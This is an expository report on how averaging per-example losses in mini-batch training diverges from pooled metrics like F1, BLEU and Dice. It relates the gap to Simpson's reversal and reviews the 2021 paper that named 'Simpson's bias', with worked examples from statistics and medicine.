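# How mini-batch training losses diverge from population-level metrics, and the analogy with Simpson's reversal

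## Averaged losses and pooled metrics

A machine learning model is usually trained to lower a loss, a measure of error computed on single examples and then averaged, but judged by a population metric, a score over a whole data set. Examples of population metrics include F1 for classifiers, BLEU for machine translation and Dice for outlining organs in medical scans. Many of these metrics are ratios, and the average of ratios computed on single examples generally differs from the ratio of the totals. One model can therefore beat another on the average but lose on the totals. A related effect, long known to statisticians, is Simpson's reversal, in which one option does better in every subgroup yet worse in the combined data. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied the gap between averaged losses and population metrics in natural language processing and named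 it after the reversal.

### Training on an average

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. The training data consist of examples, each of which pairs an input $x_i$ (a photograph, a sentence) with the answer $y_i$ that the model ought to give, its label. A sample-level loss $\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$ measures the error on one example. For a numerical prediction it might be the squared difference from the right value. For a choice among classes it is usually cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right class. Training looks for parameters that make the average small:

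$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

The usual method is gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla L$ is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. The program moves every parameter a small step against its slope, recomputes the slopes, and repeats. An exact gradient requires a full pass over the data for every step, so in practice the program averages the gradient over a small random subset, called a mini-batch, and draws a new one for the next step. A mini-batch typically contains 32 to 512 examples, according to Li and Wu (2026), in *A stochastic gradient algorithm for non-separable optimization with convergence guarantee*. *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives figures for a standard image classifier trained on 1.28 million pictures.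 Making 90 passes over the data in batches of 256 takes 450,000 steps, and the same number of exact steps would require 5,000 times as much computation.

What licenses the shortcut is that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If the program picks example $i$ at random, with equal chances, the expected value of its gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_i\,\nabla \ell_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla \ell_i = \nabla L .$$

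One example's gradient may point far from the true gradient, but it is an unbiased estimate because the errors cancel on average. A larger batch keeps the estimate unbiased and makes it less noisy. *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (2026) notes that the parameters change after every batch, so a pass through all the batches does not reproduce a single step using the true gradient. Each batch gradient is still right on average at the parameters where the program computed it.

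All of this depends on the objective being an average over examples. Li and Wu contrast such objectives with coupled ones, which are computed from the outputs for the whole data set at once. Computing a coupled objective on a batch alone changes the objective, so the batch gradient need not estimate the full gradient. A metric is separable if it equals an average over examples or an increasing function of one. Root-mean-square error is separable because it is the square root of the average squared error, and the square root is an increasing function. Optimizing the average also optimizes a separable metric. F1, BLEU and Dice are not separable.

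### From counts to F1

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 scans, 40 of which show a tumour, and flags 50 scans, 30 of them correctly. Those 30 are true positives (TP), the 20 false alarms are false positives (FP), the 10 missed tumours are false negatives (FN), and the other 940 scans are true negatives (TN). Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, here 970/1,000 = 0.97, which is only slightly better than the 0.96 a program would score by never flagging anything. Precision and recall leave out the true negatives. Precision is TP/(TP + FP), the share of flagged scans that show a tumour, here 30/50 = 0.60. Recall is TP/(TP + FN), the share of tumours found, here 30/40 = 0.75.

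F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ through their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. Substituting the counts gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{2\,TP}{\text{actual positives}+\text{predicted positives}} .$$

For the scans this is 60/90, or 0.67. The last expression is also the Dice coefficient, which Lee Dice and Thorvald Sørensen introduced in the 1940s to measure the overlap of two sets. It is twice the size of the overlap divided by the sum of the two set sizes. Binary F1 and Dice are the same quantity, but by custom different fields use F1 for lists of decisions and Dice for the pixels of an image.

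F1 is not separable, because the value of one decision depends on how the model did on all the other examples, and no fixed per-example loss can reflect that. If the classifier flags additional scans and a fraction $q$ of them are tumours, the numerator of F1 grows by $2q$ per scan and the denominator by 1, so F1 rises exactly when $q$ exceeds half of the current F1. Extra flags therefore help if more than one in ten are correct when F1 is 0.2, but more than four in ten must be correct when it is 0.8. Accuracy, by contrast, improves whenever more than half of the extra flags are correct, regardless of the results on other scans.

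### A ratio of sums is a weighted average

Accuracy, precision, recall and binary F1 share a form that Yuan and colleagues call a ratio of sums. Give each unit of data (an example, an image, a sentence) a numerator $A_i$ and a denominator $B_i$. The pooled score divides the totals, and the averaged score takes the ratio $r_i = A_i/B_i$ for every unit and then the plain mean:

$$\text{pooled} = \frac{\sum_i A_i}{\sum_i B_i}, \qquad \text{averaged} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{A_i}{B_i}.$$

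Since $A_i = r_i B_i$, the pooled score is itself an average of the ratios, with unequal weights:

$$\text{pooled} = \sum_i w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{B_i}{\sum_j B_j}.$$

So the two scores use the same ratios and differ only in how much each one counts. The size of the difference follows in one line. The covariance of $r$ and $B$ is the mean of $r_iB_i$ minus the product of their means, and the mean of $r_iB_i$ is the mean of $A_i$. Dividing by the mean denominator $\bar B$ gives

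$$\text{pooled} - \text{averaged} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,B)}{\bar B}.$$

The formula is exact and has been known in survey statistics since 1954, when Hartley and Ross used it to correct the bias of averaged ratios, as Worthley (1967) recounts in *Unbiased Ratio-Type Estimators*. The two scores agree when the covariance is zero. Yuan and colleagues note that this happens when every unit has the same denominator, as with accuracy, or when every unit has the same ratio. It also happens when the denominators and ratios both vary but are uncorrelated.

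Two rows of data are enough to reverse a ranking. The metric is recall, so $B_i$ is the number of actual positives in row $i$, and $A_i$ is the number of those that a model finds.

| | Actual positives | Found by model 1 | Found by model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | 9 (recall 0.90) | 6 (recall 0.60) |
| Row 2 | 90 | 45 (recall 0.50) | 54 (recall 0.60) |
| Averaged score | | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Pooled score | | 0.54 | 0.60 |

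Model 1 has the better average ratio but the worse pooled ratio, because it does well in the small row and badly in the large one. Its ratios deviate from their mean by +0.2 and −0.2, while the denominators deviate from theirs by −40 and +40, so the covariance is −8. Dividing by the mean denominator of 50 gives −0.16, which is the full difference between the average of 0.70 and the pooled value of 0.54. Neither model does better in both rows, so this is a conflict between two averages rather than a Simpson's reversal.

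The right score depends on the task. If each row is a patient, a hospital may well want every patient to count equally, in which case it should report the averaged score. Problems arise when a task uses the pooled score but training optimizes the averaged one.

Recall is easy to correct by weighting the rows. The data alone fix the number of actual positives, so the weights are the same for every model and an engineer can apply them before training begins. Recall on a fixed data set is in fact separable, because counting true positives and dividing by a constant is an average over examples. The error comes only from averaging the recalls of separate rows. Precision and F1 have predicted positives in the denominator, and those change with every adjustment of the model, so no weights chosen in advance will stay correct.

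Computing the Dice score on single examples makes the problem worse, because a negative scan that the model doesn't flag has a score of 0/0. Practitioners usually add a smoothing constant to the numerator and denominator to keep the ratio defined, but the constant also affects the averaged score.

### Four sources of mismatch

Averaging ratios is only one of four reasons a test score may not improve as the loss falls, and experiments often mix these reasons.

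One source of error is the surrogate, a smooth function that replaces a count. A scan is flagged only if the model's probability crosses a threshold, so the count of true positives stays flat under small changes to the parameters and then jumps. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't optimise it. Engineers therefore use the model's probability in place of the decision, or train on cross-entropy. Yuan and colleagues set this error aside as a limit of particular learning algorithms. They reason, soundly, that reinforcement learning can optimise per-example accuracy exactly, because it needs only the score of each decision and not its slope.

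Averaging ratios is a different kind of error, because a perfect optimiser would not remove it. The optimiser would find the model with the highest averaged score, but that score is the wrong objective.

A third mismatch arises when a program pools the counts, but only within each mini-batch. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) call this the batch-to-population gap in *B2P-Corr*. They study correlation, which depends on means and variances over the whole data set, but any non-separable metric has such a gap.

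Finally, training data differ from test data. *Gradient Descent with Stochastic Subspaces via Persistence of Memory* (2026) describes the training average as an unbiased estimate of the expected loss over an unknown distribution. This holds for parameters chosen without looking at the data, but once the parameters have been fitted to the training examples, the training loss tends to be lower than the expected loss.

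The surrogate loss and the change from training to test data affect plain accuracy just as much. Only the averaging of ratios and the small batch size involve the arithmetic that also produces Simpson's reversal. When an experiment trains with a smoothed Dice loss on single sentences and reports F1 on a test set, the surrogate, the averaging of ratios and the change of data can all affect the result, so a poor result alone does not show which of them is responsible.

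### What a larger batch can repair

A program can compute a ratio for each of the $b$ units in a batch and average the ratios. The expected result is the averaged score for any $b$, so if the target is the pooled score, even a batch of ten thousand gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Alternatively, the program can sum the numerators and denominators separately across the batch and divide the totals. The expected result still differs from the pooled score, but the difference shrinks as $b$ grows.

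Chemists have met the same fork. Ogliore, Huss and Nagashima (2011), in *Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis*, examined a technique that measures the ratio of two isotopes by counting ions over many short cycles. Laboratories customarily computed a ratio per cycle and averaged, in the widespread belief that dividing the total counts would give the same answer. For independent counts that follow the Poisson distribution, with $m$ expected counts per cycle in the denominator and $n$ cycles, Ogliore and colleagues derived relative biases of about

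$$\frac{1}{m}+\frac{2}{m^2}\ \text{ for the mean of ratios}, \qquad \frac{1}{nm}+\frac{2}{n^2m^2}\ \text{ for the ratio of totals.}$$

With 10 counts per cycle and 100 cycles, the averaged ratio is about 12% too high, and the ratio of totals is 0.1% too high. Adding a thousand cycles would not reduce the 12% error. The error is upward here because cycles whose denominators are small by chance have large ratios, so the ratio and its denominator have a negative covariance. With a machine-learning metric, the error can be in either direction.

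For a ratio pooled within a random batch, the general result comes from a short expansion. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the means of the numerators and denominators over the population, $R = \mu_A/\mu_B$ the pooled score, and $\bar A_b$ and $\bar B_b$ the batch means. The error of the batch ratio is exactly $(\bar A_b - R\bar B_b)/\bar B_b$. The top has expectation zero. The bottom moves together with the top, however, and that leaves a residue. Replacing $1/\bar B_b$ by its first-order approximation around $\mu_B$ and taking expectations gives

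$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\bar A_b}{\bar B_b}\right] \approx R + \frac{1}{b}\cdot\frac{R\,\operatorname{Var}(B)-\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)}{\mu_B^{2}} .$$

Worthley credits this leading term to the survey statistician William Cochran, who also showed that the bias disappears when the relation between the numerators and denominators is a straight line through the origin. The omitted terms shrink at least as fast as $1/b^2$.

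Model 1 from the table makes the formula concrete. Let half of a large population look like row 1 and half like row 2, and draw batches of rows at random. The expansion predicts an expected batch recall of $0.54 + 0.058/b$. Exact enumeration gives:

| Rows per batch | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected pooled recall of model 1 | 0.700 | 0.620 | 0.569 | 0.550 | 0.544 | 0.540 |

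The approximation is poor for the smallest batches and good by batches of 16. A batch of one row reproduces the averaged score, so averaging per-unit ratios is the extreme case of pooling in batches. Model 2, whose recall is 0.60 in every row, scores 0.60 at any batch size. On average, the wrong model therefore scores higher with batches of one or two rows, and the right model scores higher with batches of four or more.

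For F1 over single decisions, the same expansion shows that the batch score is too low on average by roughly $F_1(1-F_1)$ divided by the expected number of actual plus predicted positives in the batch. The tumour classifier has 90 of these per 1,000 scans, so a batch of 256 contains about 23, and its F1 is about 0.01 too low on average. For a batch of 64, the formula gives about 0.04, but the terms it neglects begin to matter at that size. The number of positives in a batch is therefore worth tracking, since it can be tiny even when the batch seems large enough.

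A biased score harms training only through its gradient. A bias that was the same for all parameter values would not affect the gradient, but the bias generally varies because the variances and covariances in the formula change with the model. The gradient then also has an error of order $1/b$. Yan and colleagues proved a bias of that order for the gradients of two correlation measures. Li and Wu call the discrepancy structural, to distinguish it from sampling noise. Averaging over more batches of the same size reduces the noise but not the bias.

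### When the two scores agree

A model that makes no mistakes has a ratio of 1 in every unit where the ratio is defined. Any weighted average of ones is 1, so this model maximises the averaged score, the pooled score and accuracy. If training can reach such a model, it hardly matters which score it optimises. The scores can conflict only when the model makes errors that it cannot avoid or has not yet removed, because which errors are best to accept then depends on how the units are weighted.

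Noisy labels are the best-studied source of such errors. In *On Image Segmentation With Noisy Labels*, Nordström, Söderberg and colleagues (2022) derived the optimal outline of an organ when annotators disagree about its edge. To maximise accuracy, the outline should include the pixels that more than half of the annotators would mark. To maximise Dice, the threshold drops to half of the best attainable Dice score. If that best score is 0.8, a pixel that 45% of annotators mark belongs inside the outline for Dice and outside it for accuracy. When the labels permit a perfect Dice of 1, both thresholds are one half and the two optimal outlines have the same volume. *Marginal Thresholding in Noisy Image Segmentation* (2023) applies this to training. Cross-entropy, which targets accuracy, and a smoothed Dice loss should produce similar Dice scores when noise is low, and the Dice loss should score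 increasingly higher as noise grows. These results compare accuracy with Dice, but they bear directly on averaging because Yuan and colleagues proved that Dice averaged over single decisions, with a positive smoothing constant, ranks models exactly as accuracy does.

Limited capacity has the same effect even without noise. A model too simple to fit both rows of the recall table must miss some positives, and the averaged score penalises each miss less in the large row than in the small one. Incomplete training also has this effect, because the weights influence the path the model takes during training, and a run that stops early leaves it partway along that path. Li and Wu note that heavily over-parameterised networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. For these networks, the conflict on the training set may fade before the run ends, but it can return on the test set, where they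 still make mistakes and the averaged and pooled scores can again rank two of them in opposite orders.

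## Simpson's reversal and what the analogy shows

Between 1972 and 1985, surgeons treated two groups of 350 kidney-stone patients, one with open surgery and the other with a keyhole operation. The keyhole operation had the higher success rate overall, but open surgery had the higher rate for small stones and for large ones.

| | Open surgery | Keyhole operation |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
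| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

This is a Simpson's reversal. Doctors tended to reserve open surgery for large stones, which are harder to treat by either method. Three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with less than a quarter of the others. Each overall rate is a weighted average of the two rates above it, and the weights differ between the two columns. *Causal Confirmation Measures* recalculated both overall rates using the mix of stone sizes among all 700 patients, which gave 83% for open surgery and 78% for the other treatment.

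As Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2024) point out in *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle*, a reversal also requires both rates in one group to be higher than both rates in the other, as they are here. A related test, Cornfield's inequality, requires success rates to differ more between the groups than between the operations. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* applies it to these patients, whose success rates differ by 16 percentage points between small and large stones but by only 5 points between the operations. Meeting this condition is not enough to produce a reversal, because if both operations had been used on the same mix of stones, the one with the higher success rate in each group would also have had the higher rate overall.

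Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, traces the effect to Karl Pearson and colleagues in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903, who described associations that appear or vanish when groups are combined. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel published a true reversal in 1934. The effect is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, although his own example was not a reversal either. Simpson (1951), in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, imagined that a baby had dirtied some of the cards in a pack. Red cards are slightly more likely than black ones to be plain (not a king, queen or knave) among both the dirty and the clean cards. The link disappears in the full pack, where 20 of the 26 cards of each colour are plain. Simpson then relabelled the same numbers as a medical trial, in which a treatment helps both men and women but makes no difference overall. He thought the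 combined table gave the sensible answer for the cards, but that the separate tables did for the patients.

### The sure-thing principle

Reversals seem to contradict the sure-thing principle, a rule of rational choice that Leonard Savage proposed in 1954. A businessman is considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy it without knowing who will win. More generally, anyone who would prefer one act to another if they knew an event would occur, and also if they knew it would not, should prefer that act when they don't know whether the event will occur.

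In a 1972 paper, Colin Blyth gave Simpson's paradox its name and argued that the principle can fail. His method turns any reversal into a bet. With the kidney-stone data, a gambler chooses an operation, draws at random one of the patients who had it, and wins a dollar if the treatment succeeded. A gambler who knows the stone will be small should choose open surgery, and so should one who knows it will be large. But a gambler who doesn't know the stone's size should choose the keyhole operation, which wins 83% of the time. All three choices are correct, and together they violate the principle as Savage worded it.

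Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that the principle needs a condition Savage left unstated, which is that the choice must not change the probability of the event. Buying a property does not affect who becomes president, but the gambler's choice of operation changes the chance of drawing a patient with a small stone, from 25% for open surgery to 77% for the keyhole operation. Pearl credits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with a version of this objection that uses no numbers. If the election is for mayor, and the purchase makes a disastrous candidate more likely to win, then buying could be wise after either result but foolish before the vote.

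The principle holds if the action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. Under that condition, an action that raises the chance of success in every subgroup also raises it in the whole population, because the overall chance is a weighted average of the subgroup chances and the weights are the same with or without the action. A reversal therefore refutes only the version without the condition. A surgeon's choice of operation does not affect the size of the patient's stone, so the principle applies and the surgeon can rely on it.

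The averaged score of a machine learning model meets this condition because each group has the same weight for every model. A model that does better in every group therefore has the better averaged score, but it may not have the better pooled score if the weights depend on the model.

### How often reversals occur

In 2009, Pavlides and Perlman estimated how often a reversal would occur by chance in tables with two treatments, two outcomes and two groups. They drew each table's eight proportions at random, with all combinations equally likely. *Association and Simpson conversion in $2 \times 2 \times 2$ contingency tables* (2018) reports that they presented a proof by Hadjicostas that the probability of a reversal is 1 in 60. By symmetry, the same treatment does better in both groups in half of all such tables, so about 1 in 30 of those reverses.

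The figure depends on how the random tables are drawn. It rises to 2.67% under the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice in statistics that makes extreme proportions more likely, and Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan obtained 4.29% with a distribution that favours extremes even more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) questions how much such estimates mean for real data, which researchers can divide into groups in many ways. The estimates are even less informative about trained models, whose scores and denominators do not resemble random draws, but they do show that a reversal can occur without an elaborately contrived example.

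### Two classifiers

The same reversal can occur with precision, the share of flagged items that are truly positive. Suppose classifiers A and B run on the same data, which consist of an easy group and a hard group.

| Precision | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy group | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Hard group | 45 of 90 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Averaged score | 70% | 60% |
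| Pooled score | 54 of 100 (54%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

Classifier A is ahead by 10 points in each group but behind by 22 points overall, because 90 of its 100 flags are in the hard group, while 90 of B's 100 are in the easy one. The hard group corresponds to the large stones, but doctors decided which patients had open surgery, whereas each classifier's own output determines where its flags fall.

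F1 can reverse too, even though its denominator also includes the number of actual positives, which is the same for both models. Suppose each group contains 50 actual positives.

| F1 | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy group | 45 correct of 50 flagged (0.90) | 44 correct of 50 flagged (0.88) |
| Hard group | 50 correct of 350 flagged (0.25) | 12 correct of 50 flagged (0.24) |
| Averaged score | 0.575 | 0.56 |
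| Pooled score | 0.38 | 0.56 |

In the hard group, A finds every positive but raises 300 false alarms. If B flagged 300 more items in that group, 38 of them correctly, its success rate on those items would be 12.7%. Extra flags raise F1 when their success rate is more than half the current F1. That threshold is 12% within the hard group, so the group's F1 would rise from 0.24 to 0.25, but it is 28% for the pooled data, so the same flags would substantially lower the pooled F1. Training on the average of the two group scores would therefore tend to push a model like B toward one like A.

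### The condition on the weights

Write $r_i^A$ and $r_i^B$ for the two models' ratios in group $i$, and $w_i^A$ and $w_i^B$ for their weights in the pooled score, which are proportional to the denominators. Adding and subtracting $\sum_i w_i^A r_i^B$ splits the difference between the pooled scores into two parts:

$$\text{pooled}_A-\text{pooled}_B=\underbrace{\sum_i w_i^A\,(r_i^A-r_i^B)}_{\text{difference in ratios}}+\underbrace{\sum_i (w_i^A-w_i^B)\,r_i^B}_{\text{difference in weights}} .$$

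If A wins every group, the first part is positive. A reversal then requires the second part to be negative and larger in size. If the two models have the same weights, the second part is zero and no reversal is possible. Blyth gave essentially this explanation of the paradox in 1972, as *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) recounts. In all three examples, the difference in weights overwhelms the difference in ratios:

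| Percentage points (F1 × 100) | From the ratios | From the weights | Pooled difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery minus keyhole operation | +4.8 | −9.4 | −4.6 |
| Precision, A minus B | +10.0 | −32.0 | −22.0 |
| F1, A minus B | +1.2 | −19.2 | −18.0 |

For two models tested on the same data, the weights can differ only if the models' outputs affect the metric's denominator, as they do for precision and F1, whose denominators include the number of flagged items. Accuracy divides by the number of examples and recall by the number of actual positives, so neither can reverse when the data alone determine the groups. The averaged and pooled recall of two models can still disagree, as in the earlier example where each model did better on one row.

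BLEU scores a machine translation by the words and short phrases it shares with a human translation. It divides by counts taken from the machine's output, so the length of that output affects the weights. BLEU also multiplies several ratios together instead of using a single ratio of sums, so a reversal can occur even between two systems whose translations all have the same length.

Accuracy is no longer protected from reversal if the groups depend on the model. Suppose an engineer sorts each model's answers by the model's confidence and compares accuracy at each confidence level. The two models may place different numbers of answers at each level, so the weights differ again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from American schools. Between 1992 and 2002, the average verbal score on the SAT, a college admission test, rose from 501 to 516, yet it fell among students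 at every grade level from A+ to C. The likely reason is more generous grading. The best B students moved up to A−, where they were among the weakest, so both groups' averages fell without any student doing worse. Comparing models within groups that depend on the models can mislead in the same way.

### How the batches are drawn

Mini-batches also group the data, because a program that pools counts during training does so only within each batch. Larger batches bring the expected score closer to the pooled score, as shown earlier, but only if the program draws them at random from the whole data set. If it draws each batch from a single group, larger batches bring the batch score closer to that group's score, and the average over batches closer to the average over groups.

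The F1 example shows how much this matters. Let each group contain 1,000 examples, and let half of the single-group batches come from each. The approximation used earlier for F1 in small batches gives these expected scores:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Random batches of 256 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Random batches, very large | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Single-group batches of 256 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
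| Single-group batches, very large | 0.575 | 0.56 |

Random batches of 256 already rank the classifiers correctly for the pooled score, but single-group batches of 256 rank them incorrectly, and making those batches larger does not fix this. Drawing more batches from the hard group would not help either. The share of batches from each group is the same for both models, so the condition of the sure-thing principle holds. Because A does better in both groups at these batch sizes, it also does better on average, whatever that share is.

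Single-group batches can arise when a program groups sentences by language or scans by hospital, or reads a sorted file without shuffling it. In general, as batches grow, the expected score approaches an average of the pooled scores for each kind of batch, each computed on that kind's mix of examples. An engineer who wants the pooled score for the whole data set therefore needs large, well-mixed batches.

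### How far the analogy holds

Yuan and colleagues chose the name Simpson's bias because they saw a shared cause with Simpson's reversal. In their account, people find reversals surprising because they confuse the average of the group scores with the score of the combined data, and designers of training losses can make the same mistake. The arithmetic supports this comparison, since both effects depend on the fact that a ratio of totals is a weighted average of ratios.

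Training can go wrong without a Simpson's reversal, however. An optimiser of the averaged score makes the wrong choice whenever another model has the higher pooled score, even if each model wins some groups. Graduate admissions at Berkeley, perhaps the most famous example of the paradox, have this weaker form. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* gives the rates for six subjects:

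| Subject | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men admitted | 62% | 63% | 37% | 33% | 28% | 6% |
| Women admitted | 82% | 68% | 34% | 35% | 24% | 7% |

Across the six subjects, about 45% of the men and 30% of the women were admitted, although women had the higher admission rate in four of them. Most of the women had applied to subjects that rejected most applicants of either sex. When University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* weighted the subjects by their total number of applicants, the average rates were 39% for men and 43% for women. Which sex has the higher average depends on the weights, but neither has the higher rate in every subject.

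Only the weaker form is possible when each unit is a single yes-or-no decision. If A is right on every example where B is right, and on some others too, then A has no more false positives or false negatives than B and at least as many true positives, so its pooled precision and F1 can't be lower. A true reversal requires units that contain several decisions, such as sentences, images or groups of patients, because a model can improve the ratio in such a unit while making more mistakes in it. In the hard group of the F1 example, A scores higher than B despite making 300 errors to B's 76. Simpson's bias, the gap between the averaged and pooled scores, is therefore a much wider category than Simpson's reversal. The 1-in-60 estimate counts only reversals, so it is a poor guide to how often training on an averaged score favours the wrong model.

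### Observing a reversal and acting on it

Yuan and colleagues separate the question of why a reversal seems impossible at first from the question of which figures to act on, and their paper addresses only the first. Pearl similarly distinguishes the reversal, which is arithmetic, from the paradox, which is the surprise it causes. He attributes the surprise to people reading statistics as causal claims. A drug that leaves everyone's sex unchanged cannot harm both men and women yet help people overall, but readers assume the table describes one that does.

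Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues doubt that Simpson's reversal surprises people only because they are thinking about causes. Their example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, uses two bags of marbles. In each bag, a higher proportion of the big marbles than of the small ones are red, but when the bags are combined, the small marbles have the higher proportion. The reversal is still surprising, though it involves no causal claim. When they gave university students the inequalities alone, only 12% correctly answered that the order within the groups does not determine the order of the totals. Their explanation seems to fit training losses better than a causal one, since people can easily assume that an average of F1 scores will track the overall F1 without thinking about causes. However, the survey shows only that the mistake is common, not what faulty reasoning leads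 to it.

On the second puzzle, Pearl argues that an analyst can't choose the right table from the numbers alone, but must also know how the third variable relates to the treatment and the outcome. Stone size influenced both the choice of operation and its success, so a fair comparison of the operations must hold size fixed and use the separate rows. Now suppose that a drug works by lowering blood pressure, and that the third variable is blood pressure measured after treatment. Splitting the patients by that measurement would hide part of the drug's effect, so the combined table is the right one. Under Pearl's general rule, the back-door criterion, the analyst should split the data by a variable only if it is not an effect of the treatment and it blocks every non-causal route linking treatment to outcome. The order of events isn't a reliable guide, because splitting the data by some variables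 that precede the treatment creates a false association.

The rule requires knowledge of the causes, which the analyst may not have. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan argue that in the standard example, which compares a treatment's results in men and women, sex may affect neither who is treated nor who recovers. They assume that an unobserved common cause explains why sex is associated with treatment and recovery. They prove that if this cause has only two values, holding it fixed always gives the same direction as the separate tables for men and women. With three or more values, either direction is possible.

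Pearl's reasoning also shows how comparing models differs from the medical case. The kidney-stone totals are misleading because doctors chose different kinds of patients for the two operations. Two models tested on the same data set face identical examples, so there is no such imbalance to correct. The groups' weights differ because the models behave differently, and that behaviour is part of what the test measures. In the precision example, someone who acts on B's 100 flags will be right 76 times, compared with 54 times for A, even though A has higher precision in both groups.

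Whether small groups should still count as much as large ones depends on the purpose of the task, which cannot be determined from a causal diagram.

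## The 2021 study that named Simpson's bias

In a 2021 paper at AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, Fei Yuan, Longtu Zhang, Bojun Huang and Yaobo Liang took the pooled score as the goal and asked how far training on the averaged score falls short of it. Their most useful theorem shows that a loss designed to improve F1 on text reduces to accuracy when a program computes it one decision at a time. The experiments provide much weaker evidence.

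### Three families of metric

Write $\mathcal F(S)$ for a model's pooled score on a data set $S$ of $n$ examples. The obvious way to turn the metric into a sample-level loss is to apply it to a data set that contains only example $i$. Averaging the results gives

$$\bar{\mathcal F}(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal F(\{i\}),$$

and Simpson's bias is the distance $|\mathcal F(S)-\bar{\mathcal F}(S)|$. It is zero for accuracy, and it does no harm for separable metrics such as the log-likelihood, the quantity that cross-entropy training maximises. Yuan and colleagues look for it in three families of metric.

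Precision, recall and binary F1 belong to the ratios of sums. Macro-F1, for tasks with $K$ classes, is an average of $K$ such ratios. It treats each class in turn as the positive one, pools the counts for that class over the whole data set, and averages the F1 scores:

$$\text{macro-}F_1=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{2\,TP_k}{\text{actual}_k+\text{predicted}_k}.$$

The bias appears when a program computes the fractions on single examples and then averages over examples. Averaging over classes is part of this metric and does not cause the bias.

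BLEU, the translation score, combines five ratios of sums. Taking its logarithm leaves the ranking of systems unchanged and gives

$$\log \text{BLEU}-1=\frac14\sum_{k=1}^{4}\log\frac{H_k}{L_k}-\max\!\left(1,\frac{M}{L_1}\right),$$

where $L_k$ is the number of $k$-word phrases in all the machine's output, $H_k$ is the number of those that match the human translation, and $M$ is the number of words in the human translation. The averaged version takes the logarithms sentence by sentence, and the mean of logarithms differs from the logarithm of a mean.

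### Why Dice on single decisions becomes accuracy

Let $y$ be 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and let $\hat y$ be 1 if the model flags the example and 0 otherwise. With a smoothing constant $c$, the Dice score of one decision is $(2y\hat y+c)/(y+\hat y+c)$, which has four cases to check.

| Outcome | $y$ | $\hat y$ | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True negative | 0 | 0 | $c/c=1$ |
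| False positive | 0 | 1 | $c/(1+c)$ |
| False negative | 1 | 0 | $c/(1+c)$ |
| True positive | 1 | 1 | $(2+c)/(2+c)=1$ |

Every correct decision scores 1, and every error costs $1/(1+c)$, whichever kind of error it is. The average is therefore

$$\bar{\mathcal F}=1-\frac{\text{errors}}{(1+c)\,n}.$$

This is Theorem 3 of the paper. For any positive $c$, the average depends only on the number of errors, so maximising the average maximises accuracy. Yuan and colleagues extend the conclusion to every value of $c$ except 0, −1 and −2, which is slightly too broad, because when $c$ is below −1 the sign flips and the average rises with the number of errors.

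The tumour classifier from the start of the report made 30 errors on 1,000 scans and had an F1 of 0.67. With $c=1$, its averaged Dice is 0.985. A program that never flags anything makes 40 errors and has an averaged Dice of 0.980, although its F1 is zero. A classifier that flags 72 scans and finds 39 of the 40 tumours has a higher F1 than the first classifier, at 0.70, but it makes 34 errors, so its averaged Dice is lower, at 0.983.

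The true negatives cause the collapse. Without smoothing they score 0/0, and the constant turns that into a 1, the same score as a detected tumour. If a program left them out of the average, the remaining scores would average $TP/(TP+FP+FN)$. This equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$, which ranks models exactly as F1 does. But the number of scans left to average would then depend on the model's predictions, so the program would again be dividing one total by another.

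Macro-F1 collapses in the same way. Yuan and colleagues describe its averaged form as a mean of per-class accuracies, different from ordinary multi-class accuracy. The two measures give the same rankings despite their different values. When each example has one true class and one predicted class, a wrong answer is an error for exactly two of the $K$ classes, so the average is $1-2\,\text{errors}/((1+c)Kn)$.

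### Probabilities in place of decisions

Theorem 3 concerns hard decisions, $\hat y$. A loss for gradient descent has to use the model's probability $p$ instead, and the result then depends on how the formula is written.

Suppose an example is positive with probability $q$ and the model can assign it any probability $p$. If the denominator is $y+p+c$, the expected score is highest at $p=1$ when $q$ is above one half and at $p=0$ when $q$ is below. Intermediate values of $p$ are never best, and minimizing the loss is again equivalent to maximizing accuracy.

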